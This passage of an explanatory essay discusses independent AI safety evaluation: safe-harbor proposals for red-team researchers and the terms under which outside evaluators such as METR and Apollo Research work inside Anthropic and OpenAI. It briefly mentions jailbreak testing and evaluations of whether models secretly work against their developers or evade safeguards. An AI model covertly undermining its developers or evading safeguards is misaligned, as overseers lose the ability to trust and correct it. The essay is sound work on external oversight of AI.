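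There are reasonable grounds for such a rule. A tester's request for a nerve-agent recipe can be worded exactly like a poisoner's, and anyone OpenAI caught misusing its models could claim to be doing research. A successful test may produce dangerous material that the tester stores carelessly. Someone may publish a way around the safeguards before engineers can block it. Tests of agents can also harm third parties, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests did.

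These are reasons to set conditions on testing, but an undefined ban goes much further and lets a company choose its critics. Even if OpenAI rarely enforces it, a doctoral student who needs her account to finish a thesis may avoid experiments that would embarrass the company. Outsiders also find problems that developers and invited testers miss, as Amazon's researchers did with the Fable jailbreak.

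*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. In return, developers could require testers to register, stay away from other people's systems, and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. Developers wouldn't have to give anyone an unfiltered model. If a registered tester asked how to make a nerve agent, the filters would still block the request, but she would keep her account.

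It is hard to tell who is acting in good faith. A spy could register too, and might learn which attacks almost work. If the developer judges each case itself, its critics get the least protection, even though they need it most. The developer could instead suspend an account temporarily and let an outside panel hear any dispute. OpenAI's policies already allow case-by-case exceptions for approved partners, but a researcher who has to ask first is less independent than one who doesn't.

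### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord of 29 September then encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. The report notes that it was still unclear who would pay evaluators and how much they would see.

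Anthropic began first, in October, when it gave six METR employees computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance. METR can then tell readers whether it thinks the removal was justified. Only METR has this level of access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

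Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gives a few evaluators deep access because some information about its safety work would help attackers or competitors if it were public. The evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. This is another case of vetted access, but here it serves outside scrutiny, and the public loses nothing because it could never see these records.

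OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by reward | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
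| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers beforehand |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues, correctly, that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve each member of an evaluator's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In an NPR story reprinted by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who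 founded the safety group Nightingale, also objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. The warning signs that OpenAI missed before July had not been passed from one team to another, and an evaluator reading those messages might have noticed that.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation. It said it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Some of its conditions are sensible. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This protects people if the problem is a security hole and the delay is short.

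Apollo's agreement also has useful protections. Apollo will check four specific claims, for example that models have not tried to undermine the company during internal use. Because the claims are precise, Apollo could find that one is false, whereas a general review of "safety culture" can end in polite advice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

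Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who have followed the dispute may well decide to keep quiet.

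### Who chooses the evaluators

So far the companies do. By early December METR had been working inside Anthropic for about seven weeks, and the evaluators at OpenAI had only begun. Their main reports were still to come. The accord's deadline for external auditors was 31 December.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't pick its examiner or offer one examiner better terms than another. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. These relationships give readers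 a reason to question a favourable report, though neither proves that an evaluator will hide anything.

A public body could instead appoint evaluators, as the European Commission already can, and pay them from a fee on the largest developers. Few people have the necessary skills, and officials might choose badly, so the developer should be able to object to a particular person over security or a conflict of interest. The developer would have to give its reasons to the public body, which could overrule the objection.
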